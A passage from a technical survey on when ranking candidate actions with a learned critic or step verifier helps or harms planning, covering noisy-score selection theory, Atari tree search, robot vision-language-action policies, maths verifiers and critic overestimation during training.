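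Unequal noise alone does not make selection worse than random. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study pools in which every candidate's true value comes from the same distribution, but the noise differs. In one construction, about $6 \ln n$ of the $n$ candidates (around 41 when $n = 1000$) have extremely noisy scores, and the critic scores the rest exactly. One of the noisy candidates nearly always has the top score, which contains almost no information about its true value. The highest-score rule then earns at most four times the average reward, however good the best candidate is. Choosing the highest score among the other 959 or so would earn at least half of the expected best reward in the whole pool.

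A few noisy candidates can remove nearly all the benefit of ranking, but if they are as good on average as the accurate ones, the winner is still expected to be at least as good as a random draw. This is because raising a candidate's true value, with the errors held fixed, can only improve its chance of winning. When errors are independent, choosing the highest score is worse than choosing at random only if the noisy candidates are also worse on average, as in the two-group example.

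If the true values in that example are swapped, so that unfamiliar candidates are worth 1 and familiar ones 0, with the same noise as before, selection from 16 candidates picks an unfamiliar one almost every time and earns about 1.

Which case applies depends partly on the planner's data. A well-trained behaviour policy mostly takes good actions, so the actions missing from its data tend to be worse, as in the original example. Data from a poor policy may lack the good actions, so preferring unfamiliar candidates could help.

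The natural remedy is to lower the scores of noisy candidates. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (Mahdian, Mao and Wang, 2022) makes no assumptions about the true values and judges each selection rule by its regret on the worst possible set of values. The paper proves that choosing the highest score can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even with two options and errors that average zero. Subtracting a suitable offset from each score, based only on that candidate's noise distribution, keeps the regret within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

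They also found that the plain highest-score rule already has this guarantee if every noise distribution is symmetric, as normal distributions are, even when the amount of noise varies between candidates. The guarantee is loose, since the proven factor is 24 for two options and 57,000 in general.

This does not contradict the two-group example, where penalising uncertainty works well because the uncertain candidates are worse. Subtracting two standard deviations of noise from each score raises the winner's average value at $K=16$ from 0.13 to 0.97 in that example. When the values are swapped, the same penalty lowers the average from about 1 to 0.56.

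### Rare errors in large pools

Errors need not look like random noise to have this effect. A critic may consistently overrate one kind of action, and a larger pool is more likely to contain it. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* gives the counting argument. Suppose a proposal lands with probability $p$ in a region of poor actions that the critic scores above everything else. A pool of $K$ independent draws contains at least one of these actions with probability

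$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and whenever it does, the planner picks one. For $p = 0.01$, the probability is 10% with 10 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99.4% with 512, which is TD-MPC2's default population size.

A critic with such a region can still rank very well overall. Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the critic orders every candidate correctly except the worst 1%, which it places at the top. Its rank correlation with the true values is 0.94 across the whole distribution. The highest-scoring candidate has an average true value of 0.82 when there are 10 candidates, 0.37 when there are 100, and about 0.01 when there are 512. A random choice averages 0.5, so choosing the highest score becomes worse than choosing at random at around 70 candidates. A test on small pools could easily miss this, since only 8% of pools of eight would contain an overrated candidate.

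### Tree search with a trained Atari agent

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration, in Atari video games, that search can make a good agent worse. It used publicly available Rainbow agents, which had trained on 50 million frames and scored above human level. A Rainbow agent has a critic that estimates the value of each possible joystick action, and it normally takes the action with the highest value.

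The experimenters added tree search without further training. At each decision, the search scored every sequence of actions up to a given depth $d$ and took the first action of the highest-scoring one. It used the game emulator itself, so the predicted states and rewards were exact, and any harm had to come from the critic's estimates.

With exact critic values, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that this search does at least as well as the original agent. In practice, it often did worse, and in some games and at some depths it scored no better than random play. Performance dropped most at depth 1, where the agent looks just one action ahead. Of the games tested, performance fell most in Frostbite.

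For example, in one position in the game Breakout, the ball was falling and the agent needed to move its paddle left to keep the ball in play. The critic's values for the current position correctly favoured moving left. But the critic gave the state reached by moving left the lowest value of all the possible next states, so the search moved right.

Hallak and colleagues attribute this to the training data. By the end of training, the agent almost always moved left in such positions, so the critic had trained on many of the states that followed and had learned to give them low values, because the agent was about to lose. It had rarely trained on the states after other moves, and its estimates for those had drifted up towards a more typical value. These overestimates were higher than the accurate estimate for moving left, so choosing the highest score favoured the other moves.

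Measurements in two games support this explanation beyond the single position. Hallak and colleagues measured the Bellman error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate for an action and the sum of the reward and the discounted estimate one step later. Over 200 episodes, the average error for other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the agent's usual action in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite.

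They also counted how often the depth-1 search chose the same action as the original agent. It did so in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Choosing uniformly at random would match the agent more often: 25% of the time in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite, which has 18. The search was steering away from the familiar action rather than just adding noise to the agent's choices, as expected from the two-group example.

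#### The two-variance model

Hallak and colleagues model this with two levels of noise. The critic's estimate at the end of a sequence is normally distributed around the correct value. Its standard deviation is $\sigma_o$ if the sequence starts with the agent's usual action, and a larger $\sigma_e$ if it starts with any other action.

In this simplified setting, the rewards and the true final value also depend only on the starting state and on whether the first action was the usual one. This is meant as a worst case, in which only noise distinguishes the many sequences that share the same kind of first action, usual or unusual.

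With $A$ actions and depth $d$, there are $A^{d-1}$ sequences behind the usual action and $A^d - A^{d-1}$ behind the others. The maximum of $n$ normal estimates exceeds their shared true value by roughly $\sigma(\sqrt{2 \ln n} - 0.5)$ on average. Applying this to both sides, and treating $A^d - A^{d-1}$ as $A^d$, gives the extra inflation that the other actions receive:

$$B_e - B_o \;\approx\; \sqrt{2 \ln A}\,\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\sigma_e - \sigma_o}{2}$$

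The search multiplies the critic's estimate, and therefore this bias gap, by the discount $\gamma^d$. With $\sigma_o = 1$, $\sigma_e = 2$ and $d = 2$, the gap before discounting is about 2.5 for a game with four actions and 3.9 for one with 18. In both games, the usual action could be better by 2 and still have the lower expected score.

The approximation is meant for large numbers of sequences, but depth 1 is easy to treat separately. At depth 1, the usual action leads to a single estimate, which is not inflated. In Frostbite, this estimate is compared with the maximum of 17 noisier estimates, which is inflated by about $1.8\,\sigma_e$. In Breakout, it is compared with the maximum of three, which is inflated by about $0.85\,\sigma_e$. The greater inflation in Frostbite is consistent with the larger loss there.

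The model accounts less well for the recovery at greater depths. Hallak and colleagues point out that the discount eventually shrinks the bias gap faster than depth increases it. But with a typical discount factor of 0.99, $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma^d$ keeps growing until a depth of about 50, and these searches went no deeper than 4. The exact rewards collected along a longer path may explain the recovery better.

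#### The penalty and its results

The correction subtracts $\gamma^d(B_e - B_o)$ from the score of every first action except the usual one. Within the model, the expected scores then rank the usual action and the best alternative correctly.

The search still needs estimates of $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_e$. To get them, Hallak and colleagues treat the critic's estimate for an action and the revised estimate one step later as two samples of the same quantity. The variance of two samples is half the squared difference between them. That difference is the Bellman error $\delta$, so $\sigma$ is about $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. Substituting this gives a penalty that the search can compute from values it already has:

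$$B = \sqrt{\ln A}\,\left(\delta_e\sqrt{d} - \delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\delta_e - \delta_o}{\sqrt{8}}$$

Here $\delta_o$ is the Bellman error of the usual action and $\delta_e$ is the average Bellman error of the other actions. The Bellman error is one proxy for uncertainty, and other planners use the minimum of several critics instead.

Hallak and colleagues compared median scores over 200 episodes in five games:

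| | Search without the penalty | Search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the original agent | Often lower, with the largest drop at depth 1 | Already higher at depth 1 |
| Effect of searching deeper | Mixed | Scores rose with every extra step |
| Largest gains | None comparable, except in Asteroids | More than double in several games and about five times in BeamRider |
| Asteroids | About as good as with the penalty | About as good as without it |

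A very large penalty would restore the original agent's choices, so it could not raise scores above the original level. The gains must come from states where the search replaced the agent's choice with a better one. The search provided useful information even without the penalty, but errors on unfamiliar states outweighed it.

The results are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experimenters multiplied the penalty by a constant and tried several values, so the derivation did not determine the penalty's final size. The model also assumes that the critic's estimates are correct on average, while the explanation for Breakout is that the critic consistently overestimated the value of rarely seen states. A penalty on unfamiliar actions would help whether the problem was larger variance or consistent overestimation, so its success does not show which one occurred.

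Asteroids shows that unfamiliar actions do not always cause harm. It has 14 actions, more than any of the other games except Frostbite, so the number of actions alone does not predict the damage. Hallak and colleagues suggest that differences in Bellman error may partly explain why the damage varies between games, but they leave the question open. All of these agents were trained without search. They treat agents trained with search from the start as a separate case, because those agents do not have this mismatch.

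### Critics that match actions with goals

The Atari study measured game scores without access to the true value of each candidate. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, from July 2026, uses a problem simple enough to solve exactly, so the true values are known. An agent at a point in the plane takes one step towards a goal, and the value of the step is minus the agent's remaining distance from the goal. Every step in the training data is at most 0.4 long. The proposals come from a wider bell-curve distribution, so 71% of them are longer than any step in the data. The best possible step is always well within the range of lengths in the data.

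The study mainly concerns contrastive critics, which turn the state and action into one vector and the goal into another, then use the dot product of the two as the score. Training raises the score for goals that the agent later reached and lowers it for unrelated goals. With unlimited data and perfect training, this raw score would rank actions by their value under the behaviour policy. A "cosine" version divides the score by the vectors' lengths, which keeps it within fixed limits but loses this guarantee. A hybrid adds some value training to the cosine version. For comparison, the study also includes an ordinary critic trained on the same data with temporal-difference learning.

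Each critic chose from the same pools of 256 candidates, and the experimenters averaged over five training runs:

| Selector | Regret | Share of choices outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Value-trained critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine contrastive critic | 0.644 | 60% |
| Hybrid critic | 0.856 | 78% |
| Raw contrastive critic | 0.978 | 94% |

The raw critic had 1.7 times the regret of a random choice and nearly always chose a step outside the data. As the pool of candidates grew, its highest score rose but the true value of the step it chose fell. The cosine critic's regret varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 0.346) that this critic may be no worse than chance. The value-trained critic was trained on the same data and ranked the same out-of-distribution candidates but chose almost none of them, so such candidates do not always lead a critic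 to a bad choice.

Researchers normally test contrastive critics on whether they can distinguish a goal the agent later reached from a random one. On eight standard simulated tasks, the raw and cosine critics did so in 96–100% of comparisons. But this test compares goals for the same action, so it doesn't measure how well a critic ranks actions for the same goal, which is what a planner needs. A critic can easily match both a direct step and a detour with the right goal, even if it doesn't score the direct step higher.

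The study also tested familiar candidates, in a task where a point moves through a maze. A generator that imitated the training data proposed 64 actions for each pair of state and goal. The study had no exact values, so it used the average of three separately trained value networks as a reference. It kept only the 688 of 1,500 cases in which the candidates' reference values clearly differed. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Relative regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for an average candidate.

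| Critic | Kendall's correlation | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Value-trained | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Raw contrastive | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Cosine contrastive | 0.23 | 1.15 |

As in the two-group example, the cosine critic did worse than random choice despite a positive correlation, but here the candidates resembled the training data. Damaging errors among the highest scores can therefore occur even when the candidates are familiar. The order of the contrastive critics also changed. Limiting the range of scores seems to have helped in the first problem by restraining extrapolation, and hurt in the maze by removing information that the raw score used.

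Another comparison in the maze separated the effects of training method and network design. Switching the raw critic to value training, with the same design, reduced its relative regret from 0.66 to 0.33. Switching it to a more flexible network, with the same contrastive training, reduced it only to 0.56. Making both changes reduced it to 0.04. The reference networks use the same kind of value training as the best critic, which probably makes that critic's measured regret too low, but this cannot explain its low regret in the first problem, where the values were exact.

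The differences were much smaller when the experimenters executed the chosen actions. They restored the simulator to 102 maze states, took each critic's chosen action and let one fixed policy finish the episode. The return was $\gamma^T$ if the agent reached the goal after $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. Compared with a random candidate, the value-trained critic's choice added 0.012 to the average return, the raw critic's 0.007 and the hybrid's 0.005. The cosine critic's choice made almost no difference. The gap between the value-trained and raw critics was small enough to be due to chance, despite their very different rankings.

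In two harder mazes, with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, no critic's choices were detectably better or worse than random choices. Replacing one action in an episode of up to 300 steps has little effect when the same policy takes all the others. A planner that follows the critic at every step could gain or lose much more, but the study did not test one.

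## When ranking helped and when it harmed robots and language models

A critic that chooses every action in an episode, instead of just one, can greatly change the outcome. In one 2026 test, a critic's choices cut a robot policy's average success from 75% to about 4%. In another, they raised a simulated robot's score in a maze from 6.5 to 81.9 out of 100. A mismatch between the critic's training data and the candidates does not explain the difference, because in the harmful case the same policy produced both.

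### Three robot policies choosing among their own actions

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models start from random noise and refine it in steps into an action chunk, which is a short series of movements. Different starting noise gives a different chunk, so one model can generate all the candidates.

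For each task, the experimenters recorded the policy acting alone and trained a critic on the recordings. The only reward came at the end of an episode. The training targets used the recorded next action, so training never relied on the critic's values for unrecorded actions. The critic was an ensemble of ten networks. Each candidate's score was their mean estimate minus half their standard deviation, so it was already a pessimistic value estimate.

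At each decision, best-of-K selection drew 4, 8 or 16 chunks from the same policy. These are the success rates for three policies on simulated manipulation tasks. SmolVLA was tested on the standard LIBERO tasks, and MolmoAct2 was tested on LIBERO-Pro, which adds disturbances such as moved objects to those tasks.

| Policy | Task suite | Policy alone | Best-of-K | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 4 |
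| MolmoAct2 | Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 4 |
| MolmoAct2 | Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 4 |
| MolmoAct2 | LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| SmolVLA | Goal | 76.6% | 78.0% | 8 |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.6% | 90.6% | 8 |
| SmolVLA | Spatial | 71.6% | 71.2% | 4 |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-10 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | RoboCasa | 44.0% | 45.6% | 4 |

The candidates are independent draws from the policy, so running the policy alone is equivalent to choosing at random from the pool. Selection therefore did much worse than a random choice for MolmoAct2 and about the same as one for the other two. The table's figures for selection are also favorable, because Kim and colleagues tried all three pool sizes and reported the most successful one for each suite. Choosing the best size separately for each task raises SmolVLA's figure on Goal to 82.4%, but with only 50 episodes per task, some of that increase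 probably comes from picking sizes that did well by chance.

For MolmoAct2, larger pools made matters worse, even as the winner's lead in score over the pool average grew.

| Suite | Success, K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | Lead in score, K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 | 0.344 | 0.446 |
| Object | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.359 |
| Spatial | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 | 0.363 | 0.438 |
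| LIBERO-10 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.166 |

The evidence of harm is that success fell as the lead grew. The growing lead alone is not a warning sign. With normally distributed scores, going from 4 to 16 candidates multiplies the lead by about 1.7 even if the critic is perfect, and here it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0.

Kim and colleagues checked that they had not reversed the ranking, used the wrong critic or drawn dependent candidates. They blame thin coverage in the recordings, which are finite and so contain few of the policy's rarer actions. The highest score tends to go to a rare action that the critic overrates. The policy's rare actions correspond to the unfamiliar group in the two-group example.

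Coverage alone does not explain why MolmoAct2's success rate in undisturbed scenes fell from 97.2% without selection to 8.2% with best-of-4 selection. In a simple model, an episode fails only when the robot executes a fatal chunk, and earlier choices do not affect the chance that a draw is fatal. Under those assumptions, even a selector that picked a fatal chunk whenever the pool of four contained one would succeed in about $0.972^4 = 89\%$ of episodes.

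The harm probably builds up over an episode. Best-of-4 selection can make a chunk at most four times as likely as it was without selection, but over 20 decisions it can make a sequence of chunks up to $4^{20}$ times as likely, or about a trillion. A critic that consistently scores slightly unusual movements higher could lead the robot, through steps that are each harmless, into positions where both the policy and the critic had little training data. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

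#### Small corrections with the same critics

The same critics did no such damage when they only adjusted the policy's actions. Kim and colleagues tested an existing method, QGF, which nudges the unfinished chunk toward a higher critic score at each refinement step. They also tested their own method, AGF, which trains a small network to predict a suitable nudge. MolmoAct2's average success over the four suites rose from 75.0% to 76.1% with QGF and 76.2% with AGF.

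These gains partly reflect tuning, because the experimenters chose the nudge strength on the same episodes they reported. When they chose it using the other tasks in the same suite, QGF averaged 75.8% and AGF about 75.3%. So for MolmoAct2, small corrections mainly avoided harm. They helped SmolVLA more, with AGF adding 3.6 points across 40 tasks.

AGF also raised success on a real robot arm, from 66.7% to 84.0% over 75 paired episodes, compared with 68.0% for QGF. This experiment used new critics and a version of MolmoAct2 retrained on the arm's demonstrations. The best-of-K test did not include the arm.

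The results do not explain why SmolVLA did not collapse as MolmoAct2 did. The two policies differ in size, tasks and how often they fail. A policy that rarely fails gives its critic few failures to learn from, which might have hurt MolmoAct2's critic. But SmolVLA succeeded in 89.6% of episodes on the Object suite, and selection did not harm it there.

### Plans for mazes and cars

In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on D4RL's AntMaze tasks. At each decision, a critic chose among 32 candidates. The critic came from an earlier system, SRPO, which learns from D4RL's fixed recordings. The candidates came from a fast generator that imitates a slower model of the same recordings.

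| Selection | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's choice of 32 | 81.9 | 73.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| Random choice of 32 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Single candidate | 7.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The scores run from 0 to about 100, and "play" and "diverse" refer to how the recordings were collected. Picking one of 32 candidates at random was no better than drawing only one, so the whole gain came from the critic's ranking.

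The candidates at a given moment were quite similar, with a standard deviation of 0.081, compared with about 0.77 for actions across the dataset. Yet choosing slightly better actions at every step was apparently enough for the robot to go from almost never reaching the goal to usually reaching it. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, by contrast, using a critic to choose one action per episode barely changed the return.

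Ranking still needed a usable candidate in the pool. The generator normally refines each candidate in two steps. With only one step, the score was 0 in every maze, even when the critic chose among 32 candidates. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to one-step candidates averaging several valid routes into an action that follows none of them.

The generator's training also included a small term that favoured actions the critic rated highly, so its candidates may have suited this critic better than an independent generator's would have. A second generator, built differently and trained without that term, helps to address this concern. The critic's choice among 32 of the second generator's candidates scored 82.3 in the medium diverse maze, though Reddy and colleagues give no random-choice score for that generator.

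Adding the critic's term to the second generator's training cut that score to 2.0. Ranking with the critic was safe here, but using it to shape the candidates severely hurt performance. With MolmoAct2, ranking caused the severe harm and small adjustments were safe, so neither way of using a critic is safe in general.

RAPiD's main application is driving, where the gain was much smaller. Its critic learned from an equal mix of human drives and runs of an existing planner, DiffusionPlanner. The candidates came from a fast generator trained to copy DiffusionPlanner. On one set of simulated drives from the nuPlan benchmark, picking randomly among 32 candidates scored 79.15, and picking with the critic scored 82.13. Scores stopped improving beyond 32 candidates. DiffusionPlanner scored 82.80 without the critic, so on these drives selection roughly made up for the drop in score from using the faster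 generator. The complete system took 18 milliseconds per plan, compared with 101 for DiffusionPlanner.

### Tree search that checks its plans

A critic can do less damage when something other than its own score confirms that a plan works. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) added a critic to a tree search for robot manipulation. The critic learned from runs of the robot policy Octo acting alone, so it estimated Octo's chance of success, discounted by the time remaining. At each point in the tree, the search added up to ten movements similar to Octo's proposals.

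The search ran in the same simulator as the test, so its predictions were exact. It stopped as soon as it found a plan that succeeded in simulation. A bad ranking could waste search time or decide the next movement if time ran out, but it could not make a failed plan look successful.

Octo alone succeeded in 60.2% of episodes. With up to 600 seconds of search per episode, success was 87.4% both with and without the critic. With 1,800 seconds, it was 91.6% with the critic and 88.4% without. Each average covers 500 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the 3.2-point difference is about 1.9 points, so the gain from the critic is plausible but not firmly established.

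Many failures in the shorter searches happened before the robot had moved. On three difficult tasks, 13 of the 15 failures with the critic came from searches that ran out of time on the first decision. In those searches, the critic's values for the options were all between −0.01 and 0.02. Octo was unlikely to succeed from any of the resulting states, so the critic could hardly distinguish between them. Its values may have become more useful deeper in the tree, where some branches were close to success.

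Ren and colleagues note that the search visits states Octo alone would not reach. They propose training the critic on the search's own runs, much as other groups have retrained robot critics in rounds.

### Step verifiers in mathematics

Language models that solve maths problems raise the same issue. A partial solution is the state and the next step is the action. A step verifier scores partial solutions, so it can act as a critic. Some verifiers estimate the chance that the model will reach the right answer, which is the value of the partial solution under that model. Others predict whether the latest step is correct, which is different from value because a correct step can still lead to a dead end.

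In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues trained a verifier on PRM800K, a public set of GPT-4 solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They used the verifier to choose among solutions by PaLM 2, but even simple best-of-K selection easily exploited its errors. They suspected the cause was a distribution shift between the two models' solutions.

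They then trained a new verifier on PaLM 2's own solutions, labeling each step with how often PaLM 2 completed the solution correctly from there. This changed what the labels meant as well as where the solutions came from, so the improvement can't be credited to the source of the solutions alone.

The new verifier still had errors that a search could exploit. Snell and colleagues compared best-of-K selection over complete solutions with beam search, which generates several next steps, keeps the highest-scored ones and repeats. Beam search was better with small budgets but often worse with large ones. On easy problems its accuracy fell as the budget grew, while on harder ones it remained more accurate than best-of-K. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

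#### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this reversal in two other language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes independent solutions without a verifier. They scored each method by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

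The search used either a value model trained on each language model's own solutions or a verifier trained on a public set of step labels. It considered eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. With either verifier, the search did better than repeated sampling at one finished solution but worse at 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

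Yu and colleagues also left whole difficulty levels out of the training data. The table gives the search's coverage minus repeated sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 4 in training | Level 4 left out | Level 5 in training | Level 5 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
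| Step labels, 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step labels, 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search usually compared less well on unfamiliar problems, but at 32 solutions it lost even on familiar ones. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the language model had not trained on the missing level either.

In 77% to 89% of the value-model search's failures, the search at some step discarded every partial solution in its pool that could still reach the right answer. Yu and colleagues then tried drawing candidates at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be drawn, instead of keeping the 8 highest-scored out of 64. At the setting where scores mattered least, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the draw was almost uniform.

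This nearly random draw kept a workable candidate more often than the value model's top eight did. The margin was 1.6 points on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two left-out levels.

However, this measure favours variety. The top eight candidates may all take the same wrong approach, while eight random ones are more likely to include a different approach. The value model can therefore be worse than chance at choosing a set of eight and still be good at choosing one, as its gains with a single finished solution suggest.

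### Verifiers moved between language models

Training a new verifier for every language model is expensive, so developers often reuse one trained on another model's solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested several public verifiers this way, with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. On MATH problems, search with Llama 3.1 8B improved markedly as the budget grew when it used Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math verifiers. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, it did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a verifier.

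None of these verifiers had trained on solutions by Llama 3.1, so those that succeeded and those that failed were all ranking solutions from an unfamiliar source. The RLHFlow verifiers started from the same network as the solver, Llama 3.1 8B, but this did not help; they had trained on solutions by Mistral and DeepSeekMath.

One of the RLHFlow verifiers favoured short solutions, including wrong ones. The solutions in its training data averaged 237 tokens (word fragments), compared with 333 in another RLHFlow verifier's data, which suggests that a verifier can pick up the style of the model that wrote its examples. The verifier's own ability also matters. With Qwen2.5 7B as the solver, the larger Skywork verifier worked well and the smaller one did not, although Liu and colleagues describe the same training data sources for both. Across the verifiers, those better at judging individual steps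 also tended to give better search results.

*MASPRM* (2025) provides a clear example of successful transfer. It trained a verifier on attempts by a group of cooperating language-model agents based on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without retraining, the verifier then guided a tree search by agents based on Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than when the search relied on the agents' own probabilities.

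*MASPRM* also measured what happens when the verifier moves to a different set of problems.

| Problems | No verifier | Verifier from other problems | Verifier from the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5% | 73.6% | 82.9% |
| MATH | 42.5% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| MMLU | 60.5% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| LogiQA | 36.5% | 41.8% | 45.5% |

The verifiers for GSM8K and MATH were each used on the other's benchmark, as were those for MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). Ranking still helped in these pairs despite the shift, but a transferred verifier gave only 54–59% of the improvement that a matched one gave.

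### An agent that looks one step ahead

In ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues found a large gain from a critic that ordered only 57% of differing pairs correctly. The critic was trained on games played by the same agent whose actions it ranked. Sampling four actions instead of one could account for part of any gain, so they also tested a majority vote. The vote succeeded in 56.9% of games, compared with 70.4% when the critic chose actions using the real next states.

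Most of this gain came from choices earlier in the game, and only a little came from spotting moves that finish the task. A rule that took a finishing move when one was available, and otherwise followed the majority, succeeded in 59.5% of games.

The real next state also gives the critic information the agent lacks, such as what is inside a closed cabinet. When the experimenters deleted newly revealed objects from the descriptions, success fell to 59.1%. The deletions may also have misled the critic by making full cabinets look empty, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much of the gain depends on the extra information.

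A planner has to predict the next state instead. The critic's choices succeeded in 66.4% of games when a trained world model made the predictions, and in 61.7% when an untrained language model did. The trained model was almost always exactly right when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects. The critic could still use the model's guesses about what the agent would find.

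The critic's choices were also useful for training the agent. One round of training on the critic's preferred actions, using the trained world model's predictions, raised the agent's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3% when it acted alone. Training on majority votes instead resulted in a rate of 56.9%.

### What separates help from harm

A close match between the critic's training data and the candidates is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking to help. The match was about equally close for MolmoAct2, SmolVLA and the ALFWorld agent, but ranking ruined MolmoAct2's performance, barely affected SmolVLA's and greatly improved the ALFWorld agent's. Verifiers for language models often kept much of their benefit when used with a different model or set of problems from those they were trained on.

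Pool size also does not determine whether ranking helps or harms. Ranking four candidates was enough to ruin MolmoAct2's performance, while ranking 32 worked well in AntMaze. A larger pool makes an existing problem worse, but whether there is a problem depends on which candidates the critic overrates.

How much the candidates differ in true value probably matters more. In AntMaze, choosing a random candidate at each step almost never led to the goal, so better choices could help a lot. In MolmoAct2's undisturbed scenes, random choices already succeeded 97.2% of the time, so ranking could add at most 2.8 points, while a consistent bias could bring the success rate close to zero. SmolVLA's results on the Object suite show that ranking doesn't always do harm when the starting success rate is high.

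Repeated selection magnifies any bias in the critic, so tests on single decisions are a poor guide to how much it will help or harm over a whole episode. The ALFWorld critic looked weak on individual pairs but helped a great deal over a game. MolmoAct2's critics may have made choices that looked harmless individually but did harm together. Confirming a plan in an accurate simulator, as Ren and colleagues did, limits the harm, but most robots have no such simulator.

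Most of these comparisons change several things at once. MolmoAct2 and SmolVLA differ in their tasks as well as their critics, and the public maths verifiers differ in size, starting network and labels. A cleaner experiment would keep the critic, task and pool size fixed, vary only the source of the candidates, and compare the critic with random choice over whole episodes. *CriticJEPA* came close with three sources of candidates, but its critic measured predicted distance to a goal instead of learned value, and its ranking test covered single decisions rather than whole episodes.

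## How a planner's own data can make the critic worse

Most of the critics described so far had finished training before they ranked anything. Agents like TD-MPC2 plan while they learn, so the critic's ranking determines which actions the robot tries, and the results become the critic's next training data. A wrong estimate can persist indefinitely if the planner never takes the action that would show that it is wrong.

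### Two policies in one training target

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes such an agent as a closed loop. The planner fills the replay buffer, the critic trains on the buffer, and the critic's estimates then score the planner's next candidates. The loop is weakest at the critic's target, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$. The planner's action led to $r$ and $s'$, but $\pi(s')$ is the learned policy's action, which the planner may never have tried in $s'$. If it hasn't, the buffer contains no data on what follows that action.

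TD-MPC2 doesn't force the learned policy and the planner to agree. As *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) explains, training adjusts the learned policy's actions to increase the critic's estimates, which leads to a nearby local maximum. The planner searches more widely and often finds a different maximum, especially when actions have many dimensions. Training also draws the learned policy towards actions that the critic overrates, much as best-of-K selection does.

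Bootstrapping then spreads the error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 10 adds 9.9 to the target one step earlier and, if nothing corrects it, about 3.7 to estimates a hundred steps earlier. The error also affects the planner's ranking directly, because each candidate's score includes a term from the critic. According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), the world model has the same gap in its training data, so its predictions for the learned policy's actions are also less reliable.

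### A six-state example

A made-up example with six states shows how an overestimate can last. The planner looks only one step ahead, never visits the overestimated state, and so never corrects its value.

The agent starts by moving to A or B. From A, the episode ends with a reward of 6. From B, the agent can move to X, where the episode ends with no reward, or to Y, where it ends with a reward of 4. There is no discounting. The critic's values for A and Y are correct, but it has never trained on any data involving X.

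| Move | Critic's estimate | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 6 | 6 |
| Start to B | 10 | 4 |
| B to X | 10 | 0 |
| B to Y | 4 | 4 |
| X to the end | 3 | 0 |

The estimates of 10 for moving to X and 3 for leaving it are inconsistent, but only training on the move from B to X would bring them into line. An episode goes like this:

1. At the start, the planner scores each next state by the critic's value for the learned policy's action there. In B, the learned policy would move to X, because 10 is more than 4. B therefore scores 10 and A scores 6, so the planner moves to B.
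2. In B, the planner looks one step ahead again. X now scores 3 and Y scores 4, so the planner moves to Y and collects 4.
3. The critic trains on these moves. Its target for moving from the start to B is the estimate for B to X, which is still 10. The estimate for B to X has no target at all, because the agent did not make that move.

In every later episode, the agent earns 4 when it could have earned 6. More data of this kind will not help, but trying the move to X a few times would. The estimate for that move would fall towards 3, the learned policy would switch to Y, the estimated value of B would drop to 4, and the planner would go to A.

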